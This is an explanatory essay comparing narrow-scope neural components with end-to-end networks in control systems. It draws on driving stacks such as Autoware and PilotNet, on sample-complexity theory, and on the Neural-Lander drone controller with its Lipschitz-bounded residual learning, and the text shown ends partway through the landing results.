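# Giving a neural network one narrow job inside a control system, instead of the whole task from sensors to actuators

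## What a control stack is, and what it means to limit a network's part in it

A control system turns sensor readings into movement. In an automated car the sensors are cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses), and the actuators are the devices that steer, accelerate and brake. The control stack is the chain of software between the sensors and the actuators. For decades engineers wrote this software by hand, from equations and rules. Since the late 1980s some have put neural networks into it. A neural network is a program with many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples.

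An engineer who puts a neural network in a control system has to choose how much of the system it replaces. The network can do one job, such as finding the vehicles in a camera image, while other code does the rest, or it can do the whole task, from sensors to actuators. People who favour the narrow job argue that it makes the network easier to train and check, while people who favour the whole task argue that splitting it up throws information away and limits performance. The same choice arises with drones, aircraft and household robots, but most of the argument has been about cars, so we start with cars.

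### One braking decision, part by part

Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, when a van pulls out of a side street and stops across the lane 40 metres ahead. The car should stop 5 metres short of the van. The public documentation for Autoware, an open-source driving stack, describes each interface involved in making that stop. An interface is the defined quantity that one part of the stack passes to the next.

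Perception comes first. The camera-only setup in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* runs a network called BEVDet on images from six cameras (the default setup uses LiDAR). The network outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a shape, a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. A high-definition colour image holds about six million numbers, while the entry for the van holds perhaps a dozen. A tracker then matches the van from one frame to the next, gives it an ID and estimates its velocity. Prediction adds the path the van is likely to follow over the next few seconds, derived by default from the lanes on a stored map.

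The planner receives this list along with the map, the traffic lights and the car's position and speed. According to Autoware's *Planning*, it outputs a trajectory, which is a sequence of points, each with a position, a velocity and an acceleration. To stop from 14 metres per second in 35 metres, the car must slow by 14² / (2 × 35) = 2.8 metres per second every second, so the trajectory lasts five seconds.

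A controller turns the trajectory into a target acceleration of −2.8, and a "command gate" cuts off abnormal values. Nothing so far depends on the make of car. In Autoware's *Control component design*, an adapter finally uses a table to find the brake-pedal position that gives this vehicle that deceleration. On other vehicles, the final quantity is a brake pressure.

This is a modular stack, which engineers have divided into parts with defined inputs and outputs so that they can build and test each part alone. If perception puts the van at 45 metres and keeps making the same error, the car will stop with its bumper against the van even if every later part works perfectly. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists such propagation of errors among the main faults of modular designs, along with the loss of context at the interfaces. For example, a list of positions,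 shapes and classes has no entry for the van's reversing lights. But an engineer who reads the logs afterwards can find the number 45, compare it with the true distance, and know which part to fix.

### The same job in one network

An end-to-end controller is one trained model that maps raw sensor data to actuator commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the current form for cars, in which the model turns camera images and other inputs into steering angles and accelerations, and training adjusts all the weights together. In the van example, the model would take in images and output a negative acceleration. Nobody has to label the van during training, and the network has no defined place where an engineer could read off "40 metres".

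The approach is older than most modular driving stacks. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a network that steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network received 1,217 numbers: a 30-by-32 camera image, an 8-by-32 image from a laser range finder, and one value that indicated whether the road had just been lighter or darker than its surroundings. These fed 29 intermediate units, and the output was one of 45 curvatures from sharp left to sharp right. Training used 1,200 artificial road images and took half an hour. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunshine, at half a metre per second. Another Carnegie Mellon group drove the same course twice as fast with hand-built image processing on a faster computer, but Pomerleau points out that such methods had taken many months to tune.

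NVIDIA tested the idea on public roads. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network of 250,000 weights, later known as PilotNet, on frames from about 72 hours of human driving. The network took one image from a front camera and output one number, the inverse of the turning radius (the radius itself would be infinite on a straight road). On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each human takeover lasts six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulator, that is one takeover every five minutes.

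Neither network could have braked for the van, because these two standard early examples of end-to-end control were end-to-end only for steering. ALVINN had no output for speed, and Pomerleau listed stopping for obstacles as a possible extension. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that ordinary adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the vehicle in front, controlled the speed of NVIDIA's first road car.

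In much of the driving literature, "end-to-end" has since come to include networks that output a trajectory while conventional code still operates the brake. By 2020 PilotNet worked this way, with a separate controller following its trajectory. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call a system end-to-end if the final objective of its training is a driving action or a planned trajectory, even when it has recognisable maps and object representations between input and output.

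### Errors that feed back, and roads that differ from the training data

Driving is a closed-loop task, which means that the controller's outputs change its next inputs. If the steering is slightly off, the next image shows the road from a slightly wrong position, and the next steering error can add to the first. A network that imitates good drivers is badly prepared for this, because good drivers stay near the middle of the lane and their recordings contain few examples of returning to it. Pomerleau had already warned that training must include recovery from mistakes.

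NVIDIA's team created the missing examples by adding cameras to the left and right and by shifting images in software, and paired each image with a steering command that would bring the vehicle back. Before the team had a suitable car, it tried the network on a small wheeled robot, which drove along a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The engineers suspected that their images covered sideways shifts but not rotations. After they added rotated images, the robot stayed on the path. An open-loop test can easily miss a fault like this, because it compares a network's outputs with a recording and never lets those outputs move the vehicle. Guan and colleagues make the same criticism of common driving benchmarks.

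Drift is one way a network can meet inputs unlike its training data. This difference is called distribution shift, and it often comes from changes in the world rather than from the network's own actions. In late 2016 NVIDIA prepared a PilotNet demonstration on a closed course in Las Vegas during an unusual spell of rain, and trained the network on data from that course. When the sun came out, the driving got worse, and when the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the track, the car no longer stayed in its lane. The team retrained the network on the spot with the new light and fences, and the car drove well for the rest of the show. Retraining can work quickly, but small changes in the surroundings were enough to make it necessary.

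Operators limit such surprises by stating an operational design domain, which is the set of places, weather and speeds in which a system is meant to work. Nebot and Berrio Perez recount that Waymo, a robotaxi company, began in Austin in 2025 inside a fixed boundary and widened it as data came in. A design domain restricts the whole machine but doesn't determine how much of the machine's work a network does. A network with a very broad job can run in a very small domain, as in the Las Vegas car.

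### Three measures of scope

A learned component is any part whose behaviour comes from training. The three measures of its scope are the size of its input, the meaning of its output, and its authority over the actuators.

Input size matters most for testing. With three inputs and 100 values for each, an engineer can try every combination in a million runs. ALVINN's camera image was tiny by modern standards, but the network had 1,217 inputs. Even with only two possible values per input, that allows more than 10^366 combinations. This is too many to try, so tests on images can cover only a sample.

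Here, an output has a clear meaning when someone can measure the right answer independently. The distance to the van qualifies because it could be checked with a tape measure. Having a unit isn't enough. PilotNet's output had one (the inverse of a length), but two good drivers may steer differently through the same bend, so there is no single true value to compare it with. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), a survey, contrasts PilotNet with a 2015 network by Chen and colleagues that estimates a few readable quantities, such as the distance to surrounding cars, instead of a steering angle.

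A network's authority is how far its output can move the machine. A designer can limit it by letting the network add only a small correction to a baseline controller, the conventional controller that works without it, or by having fixed rules override the network's output in certain cases. In Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco*, for example, one network plans the whole trajectory, but a light layer of rules guarantees a minimum stopping distance from a red traffic light. Indirect authority is harder to judge. An object detector sends no command to the brakes, but if it misses a van, the planner may not brake.

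The three measures can vary separately, as four of the components above show.

| Component | Input | Output | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALVINN | 1,217 values from a camera and a range finder | One of 45 curvatures | All steering, no speed |
| PilotNet in 2016 | One camera image | Inverse turning radius | All steering, no speed |
| Autoware's camera detector | Images from six cameras | Position, shape and class of each object | Indirect, through the planner |
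| Autoware's optional learned planner | Map, route, traffic lights, tracked objects, the car's own state | Trajectory | Steering and speed, after a validator's check |

The last row comes from Autoware's *Architecture 2.0*. Its learned planner takes much more structured input than PilotNet and has considerably more control over the car.

Networks with a narrow scope tend to have one of these jobs:

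- perceiving, as when a detector turns LiDAR points into a list of vehicles;
- modelling an unknown force, as in Neural-Lander, a drone controller whose network estimates only the push of the air near the ground;
- compressing a table, as in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, where small networks stand in for a huge table of advice;
- forecasting, as with SIMPL, a learned model that Autoware can use to predict where other vehicles will go;
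- tuning a controller's parameters, as when a network adjusts how hard a truck's speed controller reacts to an error while the conventional formula still computes the command.

### Two claims, which can come apart

The case for narrow scope often arrives as a single argument, but it contains two.

One claim is that a narrow component is easier to train, because it has less to learn and its training examples give the right answer for exactly the quantity it must output. A steering network has to learn which parts of the image matter from the steering alone. The early results don't clearly support this claim. PilotNet needed fewer than a hundred hours of driving, and its labels came automatically from the steering wheel, while a detector needs someone or something to mark the vehicles. ALVINN's half hour, compared with many months for hand-written vision code, is weaker evidence because it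 doesn't compare ALVINN with a narrow network. The main objection, which Bojarski and colleagues made in 2016, is that engineers choose intermediate targets such as lane markings because people can read them, and success at those targets doesn't guarantee the best driving.

The other claim is that a narrow component is easier to check. Advocates of end-to-end training concede a good deal on this point. The 2016 paper ends with a call for methods to verify the network's robustness, and in 2020 Bojarski and colleagues accepted the loss of fine-grained explanation in exchange for high performance. Autoware's developers, who plan to build a single-network driver, expect it to be hard to debug and validate. The main objection is that checking one part doesn't establish how the whole car will behave, since a detector can score well on a measure that has little to do with whether the planner brakes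 in time.

Every part of a modular stack may be a neural network rather than hand-written software. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes a future version in which perception and planning are both learned and can be trained together, with an interface between them that engineers can inspect. Version 2.0.0 has learned detectors and an optional learned planner, but its default planner is still rule-based. If the parts are trained together only to produce a good trajectory, training may shift the number labelled "distance to the van" to whatever value makes the planner perform best, even if that is not the actual distance. The interface therefore helps with checking only if training also penalises errors in the distance itself.

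## A proof and a toy experiment: is a task easier to learn in parts?

Learning theorists measure how hard a task is to learn by its sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error rate with a given confidence. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argued for modular stacks, claiming that an end-to-end system can need exponentially more examples than a system made of meaningful parts. Both worked for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems to carmakers. Their proof is about the examples an engineer needs to check a finished system, so it supports the claim that parts are easier to check more strongly than the claim that they are easier to train.

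### Rare failures take many examples to find

Suppose an engineer wants a driving system to fail on at most a fraction ε of its inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua start with validating a finished system, which is easier than training one. The engineer has to tell whether the system fails at a rate of at most ε or at least 2ε. A system with a failure rate of 2ε fails on average once in 1/(2ε) examples, or once in 500 million if ε is one in a billion. With far fewer examples than that, the engineer will probably see no failures in either case, and so can't tell a good system from a bad one. Validation therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples.

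Training usually takes more examples than validation. The classical worst-case estimate is d/ε examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the VC dimension of the set of systems that training can choose from. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which those systems can produce every possible pattern of successes and failures, so it measures how flexible the set is. With d at a million and ε at one in a billion, the estimate is 10¹⁵ examples. Training on real roads may take fewer examples than the worst case, so the two authors base their argument on validation, where the 1/ε minimum holds for any roads.

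The validation argument doesn't depend on what is inside the system, so it also applies to a modular stack if the engineer only counts failures of the whole. To do better, the engineer has to know something about how the parts fail.

### Multiplying the failure rates of the parts

Suppose the car has two detectors for the van that stops across the lane, one using a camera and the other using radar. If the car brakes whenever either detector reports the van, it fails to brake only when both miss it. The probability of that is the camera detector's failure rate times the probability that the radar detector misses the van in those same cases. If the failures are independent, the second probability is the radar detector's ordinary failure rate, and the product of two modest rates is much smaller than either.

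Real failures are rarely quite independent, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow some slack. They call an event z₁ *c-approximately independent* of an event z₂ if

P(z₁ | z₂) ≤ c × P(z₁),

where P(z₁ | z₂) is the probability of z₁ in the cases where z₂ happens. With c = 1, the second failure makes the first no more likely. With c = 10, it makes the first at most ten times more likely. In their own example, three events each have a probability of about one in a million and c is 1.1, which gives a joint probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

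The engineer doesn't know the true rates and has to estimate them from tests. The paper's main result, Corollary 1, covers this. Suppose a failure g requires n events to happen at once, and each event is cₜ-approximately independent of the ones before it. The engineer runs m random examples and finds that event t occurs in a fraction fₜ of them. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

P(g) ≤ the product over all n events of cₜ × ( fₜ + √(2 fₜ ln(n/δ) / m) + 4 ln(n/δ) / m ).

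If the tests find no failures, every fₜ is zero and each factor reduces to cₜ × 4 ln(n/δ) / m. Suppose the engineer runs 10 million examples, neither detector misses a vehicle, and the required confidence is 99%. Then n = 2, δ = 0.01 and ln(200) is about 5.3, so the bound on each detector's failure rate is 4 × 5.3 / 10,000,000, or about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. With c = 1, the bound on the rate of joint failure is the square of this, about 4.5 × 10⁻¹².

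If an engineer counted only joint failures in the same 10 million examples, the same formula with n = 1 would give a bound of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Reaching 4.5 × 10⁻¹² that way would take about four trillion examples without a failure, which is the large gap emphasized in the paper.

### What happens if the parts fail together

Now suppose that the radar detector misses the vehicle in 10% of the cases where the camera detector does. The bound on a joint failure becomes 0.1 × 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is some 47,000 times higher than if the two detectors failed independently. Dividing the system up still improves on the simple count, but by a factor of nine instead of about 400,000.

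The engineer can't tell from the tests which of these two bounds to believe. The camera detector never failed in 10 million examples, so the engineer has no cases for checking whether the radar detector fails along with it. Confirming that the radar detector fails in only about two in a million of the cases where the camera detector fails would require roughly half a million camera failures. If the camera detector fails at a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, collecting that many takes more than 200 billion examples, which is 1 divided by 4.5 × 10⁻¹². Checking the independence assumption directly would therefore take as many examples as the validation that the assumption was supposed to replace.

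The saving therefore comes from the assumption, which the paper calls a prior assumption, and not from the data. The assumption may still be a good one, because cameras and radar work on different physical principles. An engineer can easily learn something by causing camera failures on purpose, for example by covering the lens, but these may not resemble the failures that occur on the road.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend the assumption for a slightly different pair of events. One is that the detector misses a vehicle somewhere in the image, and the other is that a vehicle is in a dangerous position, such as directly ahead. They argue that a vehicle directly ahead is close and so easier to detect, and that unusual vehicles appear more often at the side of the road than in front of the car. This seems right on average, but a vehicle can be dangerous because it is doing something unusual,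 such as standing sideways across a lane, which may also make the detector more likely to miss it. In robotaxi crashes, parts of the system have failed together.

The product comes from redundancy, meaning two chances to notice the van, rather than from modularity. Two complete end-to-end networks, one with cameras and one with radar, could also provide it if the car braked whenever either of them output a brake command. A modular stack with one detector and no backup would not. Narrow parts do have the advantage of making the separate failures easier to state and count.

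### Failures that belong to no part

Corollary 1 bounds the failure rate of one module, such as the one that prevents collisions with vehicles. To get from there to the whole car, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove a second bound, Lemma 2. If all the modules work at the same time on at least half of the inputs, then

P(system fails) ≤ 2 × (sum of the modules' failure probabilities) + P(system fails | every module works).

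The last term, the residual term, covers failures comparable to a tyre suddenly exploding. The paper assumes that their probability is close enough to zero.

Burst tyres are only a small part of the residual term, which covers every case in which each module meets its specification and the car still fails. It includes crashes caused by an interface that left out the van's reversing lights, and hazards for which nobody built a module. Suppose a car has ten modules, each with a failure bound of 4.5 × 10⁻¹². The first part of Lemma 2 then comes to 9 × 10⁻¹¹. If the residual term is one in ten million, it is over a thousand times larger than everything the proof controls. The engineer has no product formula for it and can only measure it by counting failures of the whole system, which takes 1/ε examples.

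Mobileye, the authors' employer, had a commercial interest in the result, since it was selling driving technology while rivals such as NVIDIA were promoting end-to-end networks. This doesn't affect the algebra, which takes up about a page and is easy to check, but it is a reason to look closely at the two quantities the algebra leaves open, the value of c and the size of the residual term. The paper assumes favourable values for both and gives no measurements of either.

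*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022), which Shashua later co-wrote, describes the result more modestly, as a gap in the number of examples needed for verification. It also points out that the result doesn't include a case in which supervising the parts makes training feasible.

### Three sloping lines

A year after the Mobileye paper, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) tested training directly in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. (Intel, which bought Mobileye that year, helped fund the work.) Each image was 28 by 28 pixels, black and white, and contained one straight line of random length, position and angle. Lines that sloped upwards had the label +1, and lines that sloped downwards had the label −1. The network received k images at once and had to output the product of their labels. This product is the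 *parity* of the labels, because it is +1 if the number of downward slopes is even and −1 if odd.

The network had two stages. A small image network scored each image, and a second network turned the k scores into an answer. In end-to-end training, the only feedback was whether the final answer was right. Training in parts also used the correct slope for each image. Both versions had the same architecture, so any difference had to come from the training.

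With slope labels, the network reached a good solution within 2,500 training steps for every k tested. Each half of the problem was easy on its own, but without slope labels the network learned the whole task only for one or two images. For three or more, it failed completely, even after 20,000 steps.

The cause is the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. When k = 3, the right answer equals the first image's label if the other two labels multiply to +1, and is the opposite of that label if they multiply to −1. The two cases are equally common, and a network that hasn't yet learned to detect slopes can't distinguish them, so the corrections that would teach it the slope in the first image nearly cancel out.

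They don't cancel exactly, because even random initial weights produce scores that correlate slightly with the slopes. If, to simplify, this correlation is 0.1 and the second stage just multiplies the scores, each extra image cuts the useful part of the gradient by a factor of ten. At k = 3 it is a hundredth of its size at k = 1, while the random variation between batches stays about the same. With slope labels, the correction for the first image doesn't involve the other images.

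Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a version of this for idealised images, with normally distributed pixel values and a linear rule behind the labels. They ask how much the gradient changes when a different rule produces the labels. If the gradient hardly changes, following it can't lead to the right rule. Their bound on this change is proportional to (√(k ln d / d))ᵏ, where k is the number of images and d is the number of pixels in each. For 784 pixels, and ignoring constants, this is about 0.09 for one image, 0.004 for three and 0.001 for four. They also measured the ratio of signal to noise in the real network before training. With three or more images, it was so low that the noise, including rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, could hide the signal entirely.

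Parity is close to the worst task one could pick for end-to-end training. One wrong slope flips the answer and a second flips it back, so getting most of the slopes right doesn't bring the answer closer to correct. Steering is much easier to learn this way because a slightly wrong estimate of the lane's path produces a slightly wrong curvature, and the training procedure can use the error to correct the estimate in the right direction. PilotNet learned to steer from steering commands alone. The experiment therefore shows that end-to-end training can fail on a task made of easy stages, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in practice.

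In a second experiment in the same paper, a network reads a news item and divides money among 500 stocks. By construction, the item predicts the movement of one stock and the others move at random. End-to-end training rewards the network for its total gain, which includes gains and losses from the other 499 stocks. Training in parts uses an extra label that identifies the right stock. Both methods push the weights in the same direction on average, but early in training the end-to-end corrections have roughly 500 times the variance. The end-to-end network does learn in this experiment, but much more slowly, and its result is worse after any reasonable training time. This milder effect may be the more realistic picture of what happens when an intermediate label is missing.

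Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, found a similar failure with an even simpler task. He built a module of 94 weights that had to copy one of ten possible inputs to its output through a narrow middle layer, then stacked several of them. Each added module made end-to-end training take about ten times longer. With five modules, eight of ten runs hit the limit of a billion gradient computations without success. When he put four modules on top of a digit-recognition network that scored 99.3% on its own, the combined network learned nothing.

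His other test was closer to control. A simulated robot had to plan five moves on a small grid, using one module that predicted the results of its moves and another that chose them. When Glasmachers trained the modules together, the robot found the goal in 47 of 100 runs, and in the rest it just turned on the spot, which avoided penalties. When he trained them separately, each module learned its job without trouble. He calls the examples somewhat contrived, and the stacked modules in particular look like a hard case for the method because they lack the shortcut connections between layers that he lists among the advances behind very deep networks.

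### When the learner can see the working

These experiments show end-to-end training failing, but they don't guarantee that training in parts will succeed. Wies and colleagues gave the first such guarantee for neural networks. One of their tasks is to find the parity of a hidden half of the bits in a string. In a 16-bit string, 8 bits count. The seven intermediate labels give the parity of each of four pairs of those bits, then of each of two groups of four, and then of all eight. With these labels, a simple recurrent network (one that reads its input step by step) provably learns the task in a number of training steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the string.

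They extend this to any task that a computer can solve in polynomial time, provided someone supplies enough intermediate results. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these tasks are impossible to learn efficiently from the final answers alone. They also prove that the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. Seven steps with an error rate of 0.1% each give a wrong answer at most 0.7% of the time. To apply this, a control engineer needs someone who knows the right intermediate results, which are easy to work out for parity and much harder for driving.

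More recently, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, studied how the number of examples needed to learn a task depends on its number of steps. Each task is carried out by a next-token generator, a rule that reads a string of symbols and adds one more, as language models do with text. The rule runs T times, and the last symbol is the answer. An end-to-end learner is trained on only the input and the answer, while the other kind of learner is also given the symbols in between. Both are tested on predicting the answer.

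If the rule comes from a set with VC dimension D, the end-to-end learner needs at most on the order of T × D examples, and for some sets it needs that many. A learner that sees the chains needs only about D × log T, because the final answer depends on what the rule does at every intermediate string. With 20 steps, a learner that sees the chain knows exactly which 20 strings the rule was applied to, while one that doesn't has to consider about a million possible strings.

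Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) removed the remaining logarithm in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. They showed that for any set of rules with a finite VC dimension, a learner that sees the chains needs a number of examples that doesn't depend on T. For an end-to-end learner, the number can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear, such as log T or the square root of T, depending on the set of rules.

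One of their constructions illustrates the linear case. Each rule contains a hidden sequence of bits. Given the beginning of its own sequence, it adds the next bit, and given anything else, it adds a zero. Suppose the sequence starts with ten zeros, the next ten bits could be anything, and the rule runs for ten steps. If the input is one zero, the answer is bit 11. If the input is two zeros, the answer is bit 12, and so on up to ten zeros and bit 20. An end-to-end learner has to learn these ten unrelated bits one example at a time, while a learner that sees the whole chain for the ten-zero input gets all ten from that one example.

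End-to-end learning doesn't always need a lot of data, though, and the final answer can be much easier to learn than a single step. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) gives a simple example in which the first step can be arbitrarily complicated but every later step outputs zero, so learning the final answer takes no data if there are at least two steps. Hanneke and colleagues construct a set of rules for which the answer is trivial after any even number of steps and impossible to learn after any odd number, even from full chains. They treat it as a pathological case, and it requires an infinite VC dimension.

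The simple example has a counterpart in driving. To brake for the van, the car needs to know that something large is in the lane. A detector that must also tell vans from lorries has to learn a distinction that doesn't affect braking. Splitting up a task can therefore add work if the parts have to get details right that the final decision never uses.

Doron-Arad and colleagues note that a learner can ignore the intermediate symbols, so the best learner that sees the chain never needs more examples than the best end-to-end learner. They study rules whose outputs are random, where even a full chain shows only one noisy sample of each step. Seeing the chain still helps in the natural example they analyse, in which the next bit depends on a weighted sum of the last d bits. For chains of d² steps, the end-to-end learner needs about d times as many examples as one that sees the chain, ignoring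 logarithms.

### How much of this applies to a control stack

These theorems from 2025 and 2026 concern next-token generators, not controllers. They assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs, whereas a car's steering errors change what its camera sees next. More importantly, a next-token generator uses the same rule at every step, so each symbol in a visible chain is another example of the one rule it has to learn. In a control stack, the detector, tracker and planner are different functions, so an example of good tracking doesn't help train the detector.

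Joshi and colleagues discuss the case where every step has its own rule. The number of examples then has to grow linearly with the number of steps, even if the learner sees every intermediate result. Learning the same chain end to end takes more examples by at most a logarithmic factor. So in the worst case, the large saving in examples mostly disappears for a chain that looks like a control stack. Such a stack has only about five stages, so a saving that grows with the number of stages would be small anyway.

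The case for a saving in computing time is stronger. Joshi and colleagues study rules that compare a weighted sum of bits with a threshold. They show that a learner with full chains can find a good rule efficiently using linear programming, a standard optimisation method. If a common assumption in cryptography is correct, no efficient algorithm can do this without the chains. They consider this the main advantage of seeing the chain for such rules. The result also fits the line-slope experiment, where the final answers contained enough information in principle but training couldn't extract it.

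End-to-end training needs no labels for the individual modules, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledged in 2016. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) treats this as the attraction of end-to-end feedback, because the learner needs only one label per example. If a chain has 20 steps, a learner that sees all of them uses 20 labels per example. In the worst case, the end-to-end learner needs about 20 times as many examples, so both use roughly the same number of labels. If the number of examples it needs grows more slowly than the length of the chain, the end-to-end learner uses fewer labels overall.

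Steering labels also take less work to collect than vehicle positions, because they are part of the recording. An engineer with a large fleet and few annotators could therefore reasonably choose the method that needs more examples.

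## Drone flight: a network that estimates only the force of the air

Drone flight is well suited to giving a network one narrow job, because engineers can use Newton's second law to calculate the training labels for the force of the air. Labels for a single part of a control system often take more work to collect. A group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) has been testing the idea on real drones since 2018.

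The drones are quadrotors, which manoeuvre by changing the speeds of their four rotors. A conventional controller flies them well in open air, because engineers can measure how much thrust a rotor produces at a given speed. Close to the ground, the air that the rotors push down adds lift, which engineers call ground effect. This extra lift may keep a landing drone hovering just above the floor. Existing formulas for ground effect assume a steady airflow, but the flow under a landing drone is unsteady.

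### One unknown term in the equation of motion

Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, started from the standard equation for a drone's motion:

m v̇ = m g + R fᵤ + fₐ

Here m is the mass and v̇ is the acceleration, so the left side is the total force. On the right, m g is the weight, fᵤ is the thrust that the rotors should produce at their current speeds, and R converts that thrust from the drone's axes to the room's. The last term, fₐ, is the remaining force, mainly ground effect and drag. The network estimates only fₐ, and conventional code does everything else.

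This is residual learning, in which a network learns only the difference between what a physical model predicts and what instruments measure. Rearranging the equation gives the label:

fₐ = m v̇ − m g − R fᵤ

The drone weighed 1.47 kilograms, so gravity pulled it down with 14.4 newtons. Suppose it hovers 20 centimetres above the floor, and the thrust model calculates only 13.4 newtons from its rotor speeds. The drone isn't accelerating, so the air must be supplying the missing newton, and the training label is 1 newton upwards. The label also includes any error in the thrust model. If the rotors really produce 13.6 newtons, the network learns to add 0.2 newtons unrelated to ground effect, which is harmless as long as the error stays the same.

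To collect the data, a pilot flew the drone by hand for about six minutes, at heights from 5 centimetres to 1.5 metres, while 17 cameras tracked markers on it. The network had about a hundredth as many inputs as ALVINN. Its 12 inputs were the drone's height, velocity, attitude and rotor speeds, and its outputs were the three components of the air's force.

Other groups now use the same arrangement at high speed. The review *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) describes networks of about 25,000 weights that predict the error of a standard rotor model from the drone's recent motion. Engineers freeze the weights before flight.

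### Limiting how fast the estimate can change

A narrow job didn't by itself make the network safe. When Shi and colleagues trained it without any limit on how sharply its output could change, it sometimes gave the controller estimates that led to a crash. Their remedy was to bound its Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × |x − x′|

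for every pair of inputs x and x′. If L is 2, moving the input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.2.

A network's exact Lipschitz constant is hard to calculate, but an upper bound is easy. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, and each hidden layer then replaces any negative numbers with zero. That replacement never increases the distance between two inputs. The matrix can increase it by at most a factor of σ(W), its largest singular value, or spectral norm. The product of these factors over all the layers is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. A network with four hidden layers and an output layer has five matrices, and if each has a spectral norm of 2, the bound is 2⁵, or 32.

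Spectral normalisation rescales the matrices during training so that this product equals a chosen limit γ. For a network with n matrices, the rule is

new W = W / σ(W) × γ^(1/n).

For a limit of 1 in the example, the rule halves every matrix. The limit holds for every input, including those far outside the training data, because it depends only on the weights. It restricts how abruptly the estimate can change but doesn't make the estimate correct. A network that always outputs 5 newtons, for instance, has a Lipschitz constant of zero even if the true force is very different.

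### A thrust command that depends on itself

The controller first calculates the rotor force that would be needed if fₐ were zero, using the planned acceleration, the weight and the current errors in position and velocity. It then subtracts the network's estimate of fₐ. The network's inputs include the rotor speeds, because the air's force depends on them. But the controller is still calculating those speeds, so the command appears on both sides of the equation.

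Shi and colleagues solve this by fixed-point iteration, repeatedly putting the previous command into the network and calculating a new one. As a simplified example, suppose the drone needs 14.4 newtons of upward force to hover and the air adds a tenth of the rotors' thrust T, so T = 14.4 − 0.1T. Starting from 14.4, the iteration gives 12.96, then 13.10, then 13.09, where it settles. If the network's estimate instead rose by 1.5 newtons for every newton of thrust, the solution would be 5.76, but starting from 6 would give 5.4, then 6.3, then 4.95, moving further from the solution each time.

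The Lipschitz bound rules out the second case. Shi and colleagues prove that the iteration converges if the network's Lipschitz constant Lₐ, multiplied by the largest change in the motor command that one unit of force or torque can require, is less than 1. The drone's controller runs only one step of the iteration per update, so the network always uses a slightly outdated command.

### What the stability proof assumes

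The proof shows that the drone's position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

ε / (Λ × (K − Lₐρ)).

Here ε is the largest error in the network's force estimate. K and Λ are the strengths of the controller's feedback (strictly, the smallest eigenvalues of two matrices), and ρ limits how much the command changes between updates, as a multiple of the tracking error. The old command differs from the new one by at most ρ times the tracking error, so using the old one throws the network's output off by at most Lₐρ times that error, and K has to be larger than Lₐρ to correct for it. Without a bound on Lₐ, the engineers couldn't show that any particular value of K was enough.

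With invented but plausible values of 0.4 newtons for ε, 5 for K, 1 for Lₐρ and 2 for Λ, the drone ends up within 0.4 / (2 × (5 − 1)) metres, or 5 centimetres, of its target. If the network could be wrong by 4 newtons, the drone could end up half a metre away and still be stable by the theorem's definition.

The proof makes three assumptions. The first is that the planned path has bounded position, velocity and acceleration, which the engineer can arrange. The second is that the command changes little from one update to the next, which Shi and colleagues justify by the much higher speed of the motor and attitude controllers. The third is that the network's error never exceeds ε for any state and command the drone may reach. To support this, they cite evidence that deep networks do well on new data from almost the same distribution as the training data.

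That evidence can't establish the bound outside the training data. A recording gives the network's error only at the recorded states. At a new state, the error could exceed the error at the nearest recorded state by as much as the distance between the two states times the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the network and the real force. Spectral normalisation fixes the network's constant. Nobody knows the real force's constant, which may be very large where a drone crosses the edge of a table and the ground effect suddenly disappears. An engineer can assume a value, but then the guarantee depends on an assumption about the world, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's did.

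*Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (2019) addresses this gap. It assumes that the laws of aerodynamics stay the same when the drone visits states that the recordings don't cover, and it fits the force against an imagined adversary who picks the worst law that agrees with the data. This gives the controller an explicit margin of uncertainty. The margin still rests on an assumption, which the engineer makes explicit by choosing how much freedom to allow the adversary.

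### Landing, and flying over the edge of a table

In the landing test, the drone had to rise to one metre and return to the floor. Shi and colleagues plotted ten flights. The baseline controller ended with a height error of 13 centimetres, which Neural-Lander reduced to zero. Sideways drift fell by up to 90%. A simpler linear model of the force also reduced the height error but didn't get the drone onto the floor, so the network's extra layers did help.

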